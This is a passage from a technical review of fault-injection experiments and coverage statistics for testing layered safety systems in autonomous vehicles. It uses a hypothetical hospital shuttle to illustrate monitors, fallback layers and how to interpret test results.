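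For comparison, they injected the same number of faults into the same parts of the software at random times. A hazard meant getting too close to the car ahead, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane.

| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per activated fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per run | 23.3% | 29.0% |
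| Hazards without an alert | 402 | 877 |

Guided injection did better per activated fault but worse per run. In about a third of the guided runs, the chosen situation never arose, so the fault never started. A tester could avoid many of these runs by first checking whether the situation occurs in the fault-free run.

The random and guided faults also differed in duration, as well as in starting time. Random faults lasted until the end of the drive, whereas guided faults lasted only as long as the dangerous situation. This makes it hard to say how much the guidance helped, and Rubaiyat and colleagues call for larger experiments.

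The missing alerts are probably the more useful finding for layered systems, because the driver is openpilot's fallback layer. In 30.5 per cent of the guided runs with a hazard, openpilot never alerted the driver. When radar or camera data disappeared altogether, it raised an alert but then stopped controlling the car instead of slowing it down.

### Bayesian fault injection

A year later, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a statistical model to choose both the fault and the moment. Their tool, DriveFI, calculates a safety margin

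$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop. A fault is critical if $\delta$ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

Simulating every fault to find the critical ones would take too long, so DriveFI first predicts their effects with a Bayesian network, a model of how variables such as throttle and speed affect one another's probabilities. It starts by recording a fault-free run. To assess a throttle fault, it sets the throttle to the wrong value in the network, keeps the recorded values of everything the throttle does not affect, and predicts the car's motion one step later. It then recalculates $\delta$ from that motion and simulates only the faults that look critical.

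One of the researchers' examples shows why timing matters. A car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another car moves into its lane, cutting the safety margin from 20 m to 2 m. A fault at that moment raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer brake in time. With the 20 m margin, the same brief fault might well have done no harm.

The researchers tested DriveFI on Apollo 3.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. Each driving scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 possible faults per frame, or 98,400 candidates. At nine minutes per simulation, testing every candidate in one scenario would have taken 615 days. In less than four hours, DriveFI selected 561 faults from three scenarios, and 460 of them caused a hazard in simulation. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

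The researchers report a speed-up of 3,690 times, but that compares 615 days with only the four hours they spent selecting faults. Including the roughly 54 hours they spent simulating those faults reduces the speed-up to about 250 times.

The 82 per cent success rate reflects how well DriveFI chose faults rather than how fragile Apollo was. DriveFI found 460 hazardous faults among the 295,200 candidates in the three scenarios, or about one in 640. If it missed none, random sampling from the same list would find a hazard about once every four days of simulation. The random campaigns did worse than this partly because they included other kinds of fault, such as flipped bits in a graphics processor, and none of those caused a hazard.

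The campaign also provides little evidence about takeover. For measurements without fixed limits, such as speed and position, the researchers injected only half or double the true value, because the driving system might have detected larger errors. This helps in finding undetected faults but leaves detection largely untested. In separate tests on a driving system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, 7.35 per cent of the processor faults made the software crash or freeze. The researchers expected a backup system to handle these cases but did not test this.

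These experiments used openpilot and Apollo versions from around 2018, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current software, but the search methods are less outdated.

### Genetic search

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a tool that searches for harmful sensor faults and tests Apollo, which combines camera and lidar data. The researchers modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, including a broken lens, snow, a tilted lidar and interference from other cars' lasers.

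Each fault has adjustable values, such as the length, angle and transparency of raindrops on a lens. FADE starts with four random versions of a fault and runs each in the same scenario. It then keeps the most harmful versions and mixes and alters their values to create the next generation. A version scores highly if it brings the car closer to a collision than in the fault-free run and pushes it further from its fault-free path. The search ends when the best four versions stay the same for three generations.

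FADE attributes a violation to the fault only if the car completed the same scenario safely without it. The researchers used 100 scenarios per fault and repeated the experiment ten times. On average, a tilted lidar caused 95 violations and a tilted camera caused 0.6. The researchers found fewer violations when they replaced the genetic search with the same number of random versions. When they recreated selected cases on a real car, an average of 60 to 92 per cent of the violations reappeared, depending on the fault.

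FADE counts collisions, speeding, running red lights and blocking traffic as violations, but also failing to reach a destination that the fault-free car reached. This is a problem for layered systems, because if a fallback layer detected the tilted lidar and stopped the car safely at the roadside, FADE would count the stop as a violation. The search could favour such stops, because they take the car a long way from its fault-free path. To test a shuttle with FADE, testers would have to score safe stops separately.

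### Faults from written requirements

Language models can help earlier, when engineers turn written safety requirements into test cases. Abboush and colleagues gave several models such requirements and had them choose which of five sensors to disturb. For example, if the requirement is that a car must keep a safe distance when its speed data are uncertain, the correct choice is the speed sensor. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 97.5 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong choices.

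This could save engineers a lot of reading. But the score measures how often the model chose the sensor the researchers considered correct, not how often the resulting test revealed a weakness. The engineer still has to choose when the fault occurs, and the DriveFI results suggest that timing can matter a great deal.

### Injecting a false view of traffic

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inject faults, which they call hallucinations, where perception passes its results to the controller. A hallucination can add a vehicle that does not exist, remove one that does, hide part of the scene, shift vehicles' positions or delay the information. The method works with any sensors because it changes only perception's output.

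The researchers simulated a car crossing a junction where five other vehicles had right of way. They ran 8,695 simulations without hallucinations and 9,661 in conditions that could include them. The odds of a collision were about three times as high in the second group. Missed vehicles raised the odds about fivefold, and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds nearly doubled them. Errors in the vehicles' distance from the junction significantly reduced the gap between the cars but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

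The averages probably understate the danger of a hallucination that lasts for a whole run. In half of the experimental conditions, a random draw at the start of each run decided whether it would contain a hallucination, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. Across the five probabilities used, only about 18 per cent of these runs would have contained one, but the averages included all of them. Rubaiyat and colleagues avoided this problem by separately reporting the runs in which the fault occurred.

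### When the system absorbs the fault

The system masks many injected faults, absorbing the error before it can affect the vehicle's behaviour. In the tests on NVIDIA's system, Jha and colleagues injected 2,400 faults into the graphics processor. Only 1.9 per cent silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and none caused a hazard.

New sensor data account for some of this masking. The driving system received fresh data 7.5 times a second, so an error in one frame could disappear with the next. Even when the software misclassified an object in eight consecutive frames, it eventually recovered.

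Other sensors can also mask a fault. Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead in 557 guided runs, but this caused no hazards because openpilot relied mainly on radar for that distance. The lidar probably explains why a tilted camera did so little damage in FADE's tests.

The controller can also correct the effects of a fault after they reach the wheels. In one run, Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames. The car sped up, then braked enough to cancel the extra speed. In another run, on Apollo, 30 corrupted frames came too late in the drive for the car to stop in time. Whether a fault is critical can also depend on the traffic. DriveFI found no critical faults in one scenario because all the other vehicles were in another lane.

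Masking protects passengers but makes test results easy to misread. Suppose a tester corrupts one camera frame and the shuttle carries on safely. The object recogniser may have corrected itself in the next frame, so the primary layer never failed and the fallback layer had nothing to do. The run would then have ended safely even if the fallback layer's brake cable were loose. If 1,000 such runs end safely but the primary layer sends a dangerous path in only 20 of them, the campaign has tested takeover at most 20 times.

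To find those 20 runs, the tester needs to compare the primary layer's output with its output in the fault-free run. If the path is still safe, the primary layer has masked the fault. If the path is dangerous, the run counts as a test of takeover.

A tester who wants more takeovers can make the fault last longer, inject it when the safety margin is small, or overwrite the primary layer's output directly. Overwriting the output bypasses all the masking inside the primary layer, but the tester then has to show that a real fault could produce the same output. This method also can't be used to measure how often the primary layer fails. For the shuttle, it would make sense to alter sensor data to study how well the driving computer copes with faults, and to overwrite its planned paths to study how the other layers respond when it fails to cope.

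## What happened when researchers made layers fail?

Bansal and colleagues gave every design the same fault by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each of three designs ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane, for 60 runs in total.

| | No safety layer | Older safety layer | Newer safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
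| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Time taken on completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The newer safety layer, which uses the learned model's lane markings, completes more routes because it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane. It still braked when an obstacle in the neighbouring lane appeared to stick out slightly into the car's lane. The researchers call this rare, although three of the layer's ten runs ended early.

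The protected cars also took about five seconds longer on a ten-second route, though the older layer's figure comes from the single run it completed. Some of that difference arises because the safety layer can guarantee a stop only up to a certain speed. In an example run that the researchers plot, the unprotected car finished first by exceeding that speed.

The tests took place in simulated daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. The researchers assumed that the sensors worked, that obstacles were stationary, and that the learned model located the lanes correctly. The experiment therefore did not cover a patient stepping off the kerb in front of the shuttle. The ten runs in each cell of the table were near-repeats of one event, so they are weak evidence of how often the safety layer would fail on a varied route.

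### Faults that vehicle-level checks cannot detect

In that experiment, the safety layer had to detect an obstacle using lidar. Some failures produce nothing that such a monitor could detect. For example, if a fault in the hospital shuttle's planner dropped the dialysis unit from its list of stops, the shuttle would still keep to its lane and brake for pedestrians, but it would leave patients waiting.

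Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected faults of this type in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The simulated car's mission was to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. The researchers corrupted the planner's high-level commands so that the car approached a checkpoint late or skipped it, strayed towards or into a restricted area, or wasted its fuel budget. They timed the faults to start near places where they would matter, such as the approach to a checkpoint.

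The vehicle-level checks set minimums for the distance to a collision, the time to a collision and the margin to the edge of the road. The researchers compared monitors that used such checks with two that also used information about the mission. They tested each design in the same 108 runs.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
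| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle-level | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Vehicle-level, with prediction | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The completion rates have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so those in the first five rows are too close to tell apart. Even without a monitor, the car finished 44 per cent of its missions, probably because some faults were mild and only delayed it.

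The detection column contains zeros because none of the three vehicle-level quantities the monitor predicted changes when a car drives safely past a checkpoint it should have visited. No choice of thresholds would have helped, and predicting those quantities further ahead didn't help either. The collision-avoidance method intervened about fifty times per run, but a car using it completed no more missions than one with no monitor.

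The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a monitor can detect a failure only if the failure changes something the monitor measures and the monitor has a standard to judge it by. The shuttle's testers should check both conditions on paper before they run anything. If they can't name the variable in the monitor that a given fault would disturb, they already know the monitor will miss it, and they should add another check to the design instead of running more tests.

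The monitor that applied the mission rules to the car's current state detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the car completed no more missions than before. By the time a car has broken a mission rule, it may be unable to recover. The most successful monitor simulated each command several steps ahead and rejected it if the car would end up unsafe or unable to finish its mission. The car completed 52 per cent of its missions with a one-step prediction and 72 per cent with a four-step prediction, and longer predictions added almost nothing.

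The researchers also replaced the rule-based planner with a learned driving policy in a smaller trial of 36 runs per design. The car completed 28 per cent of missions with no monitor, 25 per cent with vehicle-level checks and 75 per cent with the predictive mission monitor. This suggests the original result did not depend on the rule-based planner.

To measure false takeovers, Tsai and Hariri ran the predictive monitor without faults. It rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted, but with no clear trend. The car completed between 67 and 100 per cent of these missions. The completion rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each setting had only about six runs, too few to show which setting is best.

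The researchers then examined 30 runs in which the predictive monitor failed to save the mission. The fallback layer had taken over in all 30, and they conclude that its limited abilities were the main problem. This is plausible, because the fallback could only follow the lane and slow down, so it could not return a car to a checkpoint it had passed. But detection was late or absent in 9 of the runs, so better detection might have helped too.

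In 24 of the 30, the car also had a vehicle-level safety failure. The comparison of the six designs does not include the rate of such failures, so it does not show whether the mission monitor's interventions caused some of them. A car that slows abruptly in dense traffic because it is about to miss a checkpoint could easily create a new danger, and 21 of the failed runs involved dense traffic.

The mission monitor can also miss errors, because it checks commands only against a written mission. Every fault in the experiment broke that mission's rules, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the mission itself is wrong. If the hospital's dispatcher enters the wrong list of stops, a monitor like this would approve every command on the way to the wrong building.

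### A second planner

A fallback might rescue a mission if it can make a new plan, but not if it can only slow down. Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007) proposed giving a robot redundant planners based on different models, so that a mistake in one would not cause the robot to fail. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues) describes how researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, tested the idea on a simulated planetary rover.

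The rover had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter during set time windows and return to its starting point. Its planner used a model, a written description of the rover's possible actions and their constraints. The researchers introduced 28 faults into this model, one at a time. One version of the rover had only the faulty model. The other also had a second model, which identified places by name instead of by coordinates, and a coordinator that switched planners when it detected an error.

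For each fault, the researchers combined four missions with four obstacle layouts and ran every combination three times. They needed the repeats because small differences in software timing could make a rover miss a goal even without a fault. That came to 48 runs per fault, each lasting about 20 minutes.

The coordinator could not detect errors by comparing the two planners' output, since two correct plans for the same mission can look quite different. The design called for four other checks:

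- a timer that catches a planner taking too long
- an analyser that examines a plan before the rover carries it out
- a detector for actions that fail during the plan
- a checker that confirms which goals the rover has reached

The prototype had all of these except the analyser, which the researchers describe as a research topic in its own right.

With faults present, the second planner reduced the number of failed missions by 41 per cent in the three easier layouts. The reduction was 29 per cent across all four layouts, because the fourth had long, thin obstacles that often caused even a fault-free planner to fail. This measure is strict, since a mission counted as failed if the rover missed a single photograph. *Fault tolerant planning*, another article on the approach, reports a large gain in reliability with no significant loss of performance.

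However, the rover with two planners and a fault still did worse than a rover with one planner and no fault. Powell and colleagues attribute this to the missing analyser. The rover detected a bad plan only when one of its actions failed, and by then some goals could be impossible to achieve. For example, a rover that spends ten minutes on a bad route may arrive after the orbiter has passed over. The mission can then fail even if the second planner produces a perfect plan, much as Tsai and Hariri's car failed when its monitor applied the rules too late.

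The conditions favoured the backup planner. The researchers injected faults only into the first model, so the backup never had to run with a fault of its own. They also assumed that the coordinator was simple enough to be free of faults. If the coordinator had stopped working, the backup might never have run at all.

### A protection that nobody had connected

The same laboratory also tested what happens when the upper layers of a rover send bad requests to the lowest one. *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, describes a rover whose top layer makes plans, whose middle layer turns them into requests, and whose bottom layer operates the wheels, laser scanner and antenna. Requests can arrive at any time, including when obeying them would be dangerous. For example, a robot should not drive fast while its arm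 is extended. The bottom layer has to refuse such requests or interrupt any activity that conflicts with them.

The researchers wrote a valid script for an exploration mission and altered it at random by deleting, adding or reordering requests. The middle layer rejected seven of the 300 altered scripts. They ran the other 293 on three versions of the bottom layer, using a simulated rover because a real one might have behaved dangerously. One version was well established, one was a first attempt with new development tools, and one was a revision of that attempt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each version enforced a safety rule when it needed to.

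| Rule | Established | New | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialise a module before using it | 100.0 | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| Let a higher-priority request interrupt an activity | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Complete the required earlier steps first | 0 | 0 | 99.4 |
| Never run two conflicting activities together | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All rules combined | 93.1 | 96.3 | 99.7 |

The established version had no protection for the third and fourth rules, so its two zeros were expected. The new version's zero was a surprise. Its developers had designed a protection for the third rule but accidentally left out the software connector needed to activate it. A valid mission script would not have exposed the omission, because a mission that does everything in the right order never triggers the protection.

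The bottom row shows how easily a summary can hide such a gap. The new version enforced the rules 96.3 per cent of the time overall even though it never enforced one particular rule, evidently because most of the dangerous requests in the campaign fell under the others. If the shuttle's testers reported only that the monitor caught 96 per cent of injected failures, a reader could not tell whether it missed a few of every type or all of one type.

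The new version also froze in 42 of its 293 runs and the revised version in one, which the researchers traced to a defect in the program that generated its code. A freeze in the bottom layer is a particular problem for a layered system because every layer above it controls the wheels through it. A fallback layer higher up could make the right decision but be unable to carry it out.

In 11 runs, the revised version appeared to have ignored a dangerous request. The researchers examined these runs by hand and concluded that the log had recorded nearly simultaneous events in the wrong order and that the layer had probably reacted correctly. Some runs that appeared correct could also have been failures, but nobody would have had a reason to examine them.

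All the injected requests were correctly formed and wrong only in their timing, so the experiment did not test requests with wrong contents, such as an order to drive to coordinates inside a crater.

### Two minutes to notice an engine failure

Garrido, Ferreira and colleagues measured detection and response separately for drones in *Fault Injection, Detection and Treatment in Simulated Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a twin-engined propeller aircraft in Flight Simulator X as a stand-in for a large drone. It flew a short loop from take-off to landing while they disabled its brakes, its radio link, one engine or both. They first ran one flight without faults and 14 with faults, with only the detectors switched on. Then they repeated four of the faults with a response module that could change the aircraft's course.

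The detectors were simple. The engine detector looked for a sudden change in propeller speed or a speed below 300 revolutions per minute. The radio detector sent a message to air traffic control every ten seconds and waited up to ten more for a reply. The detectors found every fault and raised no alarms in the fault-free flight, but their detection times varied widely. For sudden engine failures, the time depended on the phase of flight.

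| | Climb | Cruise | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engine fails | 0.7 s | 99 s | 119 s |
| Both engines fail | 0.7 s | 11 s | 51 s |

A safeguard against false alarms probably explains the pattern. An aircraft may slow its propellers to descend, so the detector raised an alarm only if the aircraft was below its intended altitude. A climbing aircraft is always below that altitude, so the alarm came at once. A cruising aircraft had to sink before the alarm could sound, which takes longer with one good engine than with none. This extra condition may have delayed the alarm by almost two minutes. The shuttle's designer faces the same trade-off between false alarms and delay when deciding how many conflicting lidar readings to wait for.

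Garrido and colleagues consider the detection times short enough for the aircraft to respond adequately, but their tests of the response only partly support this. They repeated the brake failure, the radio failure, the loss of one engine during the climb and the loss of both during the cruise. The detectors had found all of these within about 18 seconds in the first set of flights. The researchers did not test the response module on the failures that had taken 51, 99 and 119 seconds to detect, so the tests did not cover the hardest case, in which detection is slow and the aircraft must act.

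In the four cases they did repeat, the response worked as intended:

- With failed brakes, the aircraft had previously run off the end of the shortest runway onto the grass. It now aborted the landing, took off again and stopped safely on the longest runway.
- With no radio, it flew over the runway to signal an emergency to air traffic control.
- With one engine out, it turned back to land at once. It had completed the whole flight on one engine in the earlier test, so the benefit here was protection against losing the other engine as well.
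- With both engines out, it could not reach the airport and came down in a field that it knew to be uninhabited.

The last of these would count as a failed flight under almost any score, although it may be the best outcome available. In the earlier tests, every aircraft that lost both engines crashed wherever it happened to come down.

The simulator also introduced some faults late. The researchers had set some engines to fail gradually over 30 or 60 seconds, but a plot of propeller speed showed that nothing happened for the first two thirds of that time. One detection appeared to take 41 seconds when measured from the injection time the tool reported, but it took only 0.7 seconds from when the fault actually began.

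The researchers tested each setting once, except for the radio failure, which they switched on and off three times in one flight. The detectors and the response module were also part of the same software agent that flew the aircraft, so a crash of that agent would have stopped them too. The study therefore shows how a working control program copes with broken equipment, but it doesn't test whether a separate fallback layer could take over if the control program itself failed.

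### Several faults at once

Nearly all of these experiments injected one fault at a time, but a machine that nobody can repair may accumulate faults. A spacecraft might lose one part in its second year and another in its fifth. *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* (Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers have traditionally built spacecraft fault protection to tolerate a single fault. The spacecraft usually responds by entering a safe mode, in which it suspends its normal work and waits for instructions. This protects the hardware, but entering safe mode unnecessarily wastes mission time.

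In a project led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, researchers simulated the system that keeps a spacecraft pointing in the right direction, with spare sensors and actuators. They could break several components at once in the simulation. A diagnostic program then compared the readings with a model of the hardware to identify which parts had failed. In broad terms, the program ignores the model's description of one component and checks whether the remaining readings agree with one another. If they do, that component has probably failed.

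Identifying the failed component matters more for a spacecraft than for the shuttle. The shuttle's monitor only has to detect that the driving computer is unfit to drive, because the fallback layer will stop the vehicle whatever the reason. A spacecraft can't respond to a fault by stopping. If it turns using four spinning wheels and needs any three of them, it can continue after one failure only if the failed wheel is identified and excluded. After two failures, it has to switch to thrusters or accept poorer control.

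In the simulation, a program called a mode commander checked whether enough working components remained to keep control of the spacecraft. If so, the spacecraft continued with reduced performance instead of entering safe mode. Fesq and colleagues present this as a baseline demonstration that the approach can handle several simultaneous faults, but they give no success rates. The diagnosis depends on how closely the model matches the hardware. A simulated spacecraft probably matches its model better than a real one would after ten years of wear, so wrong diagnoses may be rarer in simulation than in flight.

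### Demonstrations on moving trucks

Disabling parts of a real vehicle at speed is expensive and dangerous, and the main examples come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Kodiak and Aurora, two American developers of driverless trucks, say they have disabled components on moving trucks to show that the vehicle can still bring itself to a safe stop. These are company claims, not results from a controlled campaign.

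A genuine demonstration like this would still have some value. It would test physical wiring and brakes on a heavy moving truck, and a disconnected fallback would be hard to hide. But a company chooses which component to disable and which attempt to publish. Its engineers will pick a failure they expect the truck to detect, which is more likely to be a lost sensor or computer than a planner that sends the truck towards a closed lane without any sign of a fault. To compare such a demonstration with the experiments on simulated cars, a reader would need to know how many attempts the company made, what it disabled each time, how fast the truck was going and how long the handoff took.

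## How good is a backup that caught most injected failures?

Suppose testers make the hospital shuttle's primary layer fail 100 times, and the shuttle stops safely in 95 of those runs. The 95 per cent is an estimate of coverage, the probability that the system detects and handles a failure that has occurred. The idea goes back to a 1969 paper by Bouricius, Carter and Schneider on computers that repair themselves.

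Coverage excludes runs in which the primary layer masks the injected fault and so never fails. For the remaining runs, papers differ on what counts as a success. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) requires only that the monitor flag the failure. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) also requires the system to avert the danger. A shuttle whose monitor reports every failure to a fallback computer that never started would score 100 per cent on the first definition and zero on the second. The second definition is more useful for a layered system.

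### Why the last fraction of a per cent matters

If the primary layer fails at a rate $\lambda$ and the coverage is $c$, failures that nothing catches occur at the rate

$$\lambda(1-c).$$

If a primary layer fails once in 10,000 hours, its failure rate is $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ per hour. With a backup coverage of 0.99, uncaught failures occur at $10^{-6}$ per hour, or once in a million hours. With 0.9999, they occur at $10^{-8}$ per hour, or once in a hundred million hours. The two coverage figures differ by less than one percentage point, but a shuttle with the higher coverage has a hundredth as many uncaught failures. To get the same improvement from the primary layer, its developers would have to make the learned software fail a hundred times less often.

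A more reliable fallback layer can't make up for poor coverage. If the handoff fails once in every hundred attempts, even a perfect fallback layer makes the shuttle at most a hundred times safer than its primary layer alone. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) makes this point about redundant computers in general. Such systems fail far more often because they mishandle the first fault than because they run out of spares.

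Their own campaign shows how much a few misses can matter. They tested Delta-4, a European design for a fault-tolerant computer network, by forcing pins on the chips of one computer's network controller to zero or one. The campaign took almost 20,000 runs of about five minutes each. Early versions tolerated 85 and 90 per cent of the faults that took effect. The final version, with better self-checking hardware, tolerated all but 18 of 4,019 such faults, a coverage of 99.55 per cent.

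The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from 99.34 to 99.70 per cent. The share of missed faults could therefore be anything from 0.30 to 0.66 per cent, a more than twofold range, and the expected time to failure varies accordingly. On a favourable assumption about how failures spread between computers, Arlat and colleagues calculate that the network should run about 2,000 times as long as a single computer before failing, with limits of 800 and 4,000. On an unfavourable assumption, it should run about 500 times as long. For a high-coverage system, the number of misses is therefore more informative than the percentage of successes.

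### How many runs are enough?

The shuttle's 95 successes in 100 runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 89 to 98 per cent, so the backup may miss anywhere from one failure in fifty to one in nine. This assumes the runs are independent and the injected failures are representative of those the shuttle will meet in service.

Even if a backup catches every failure in a campaign, its true miss rate may be above zero. If that rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ runs is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for $m$ gives the largest plausible miss rate.

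| Runs without a miss | Miss rate that 95% confidence still allows | Time at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 8 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 104 days |

For more than about thirty runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The first row applies to each safety layer that Bansal and colleagues tested with an obstacle in the car's lane. Ten runs without a collision are too few to distinguish a safety layer that works 99% of the time from one that works 80% of the time.

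A campaign is also likely to need more runs than the table shows. A test plan that allows for one miss needs 473 runs instead of 299 to support a coverage of 99 per cent. If the engineers fix the cause of the miss, they have a new system, and strictly speaking its count starts at zero. If a simulator gives identical results from identical settings, repeated runs of the same scenario with the same settings count as only one run.

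Even so, 299 runs take far less time than testing the shuttle's accident rate directly. To show directly that the shuttle has fewer than one accident in a million hours, the hospital would need about three million hours of driving without an accident. If it tested the two layers separately, about 30,000 hours without a primary failure would support a failure rate $\lambda$ of $10^{-4}$ per hour, and a day of fault injection would support a coverage $c$ of 0.99. Multiplying $\lambda$ by $1-c$ gives one accident in a million hours, but the multiplication is valid only if the injected failures are like the ones that the primary layer really produces.

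### The mix of faults

Suppose a larger campaign injects 900 silent failures and 100 erratic ones, and the shuttle handles all the silent failures and 60 of the erratic ones. That makes 960 out of 1,000, or 96 per cent.

The testers chose that mix, perhaps because cutting the power is easy to automate. If 30 per cent of the failures in service are erratic, the coverage that passengers get is

$$0.7 \times 1.00 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.88.$$

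The shuttle misses 12 per cent of its real failures, three times as many as the raw score implies. More runs with the same mix of injected failures would make the raw score more precise but would not correct its bias.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996), in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, apply to fault injection. The tester divides the possible faults into classes, estimates the coverage $c_i$ of each class separately, and weights each estimate by the share $p_i$ of real failures that belong to that class:

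$$c = \sum_i p_i c_i.$$

The number of runs in each class no longer has to match how common the class is, so the tester can do more runs where the results are least certain. In the example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the erratic failures. With only 100 runs of these, the weighted coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 91 per cent. Splitting the same 1,000 runs equally between the two classes would narrow this range to about 87 to 89 per cent, if the shuttle again handled 60 per cent of the erratic failures and all of the silent ones.

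The scenarios need to be chosen as carefully as the faults. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*, therefore sample combinations of a fault and the system's activity at the time. Folkesson and Karlsson, in *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, injected faults into a microprocessor and found that the share of undetected errors could differ by more than five percentage points between input sequences. For the shuttle, the route, weather and traffic are the equivalent of input data. A campaign run only on empty roads on dry days could overstate coverage even with a perfect mix of faults.

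The weights are the method's weak point, because the share of a new vehicle's failures that will be erratic may be unknown, and fault injection can't measure it. A tester can show how much that share affects coverage. In the example, coverage is 96 per cent if a tenth of real failures are erratic and 80 per cent if half are. Publishing the results for each class of failure lets readers apply their own weights.

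The choice of faults can determine which design ranks highest. In the experiment by Tsai and Hariri, the vehicle-level monitors detected none of the injected faults because every fault was in the mission. The same monitors would probably have ranked much higher if the campaign had injected imminent collisions.

### Detection that comes too late

A failure that the monitor detects after the crash should not count as covered. Arlat and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a function of time, $C(t)$, the probability that the system has responded correctly within time $t$ of the fault. It rises with $t$ and levels off at or below one, since some faults may never get a correct response.

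For a moving vehicle, the relevant coverage is the share of failures detected by the deadline. In the main-road example, the monitor had about 0.47 seconds to detect the failure. If it eventually detects 99 per cent of failures but only 70 per cent within that time, the coverage in that situation is at most 70 per cent. In the drone tests by Garrido and colleagues, the detector found all six sudden engine failures, but with a deadline of 20 seconds it would have covered only three.

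Arlat and colleagues found that the final level of coverage usually matters much more than its timing. In the computers they modelled, the danger of a slow response is that a second fault arrives before the system has dealt with the first, but faults are normally hours or months apart. The shuttle would reach the obstacle in less than a second, so their finding doesn't apply to it.

Average detection time is a poor substitute for $C(t)$ because it leaves out the failures that the monitor never detected. If a monitor detects easy failures in 0.2 seconds and hard ones in 2 seconds, its average would improve if it missed the hard ones. Reporting the share of all failures handled before the deadline avoids this problem.

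### Takeovers nobody needed

A monitor that stopped the shuttle every few metres would have excellent coverage, so false takeovers need a separate score, measured in fault-free runs and preferably given per hour or per kilometre. If the primary layer fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor causes a false takeover once in 100 hours, there will be a hundred false takeovers for every real failure. The hospital's staff might soon assume that every stop is a false alarm.

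Rates per computing step can mislead in the same way. Terrosi and colleagues report false alarm rates of 0.4 to 1 per cent for a safety monitor in a simulator running at ten frames a second. If the rate is per frame, as their description suggests, the monitor gives a false alarm in about two to six frames per minute of driving, although neighbouring frames may belong to a single alarm.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that put the benefits and costs of a monitor side by side. They compare the system with its monitor, the same system without it, and an ideal system whose perception makes no mistakes. If $S$ is an average score for safety and $M$ an average score for progress with the mission, then

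$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{with}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. Dividing the gain by that total gives a measure similar to coverage, but it can give a collision more weight than a scraped kerb. It is also negative if the monitor does more harm than good.

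The results depend heavily on what the scores measure. In a CARLA simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with automatic emergency braking. In 53 runs, the researchers disturbed the camera images with smoke, sun flare, missing pixels and other faults. A monitor stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly. The researchers scored the monitor in two ways.

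| What the score measures | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

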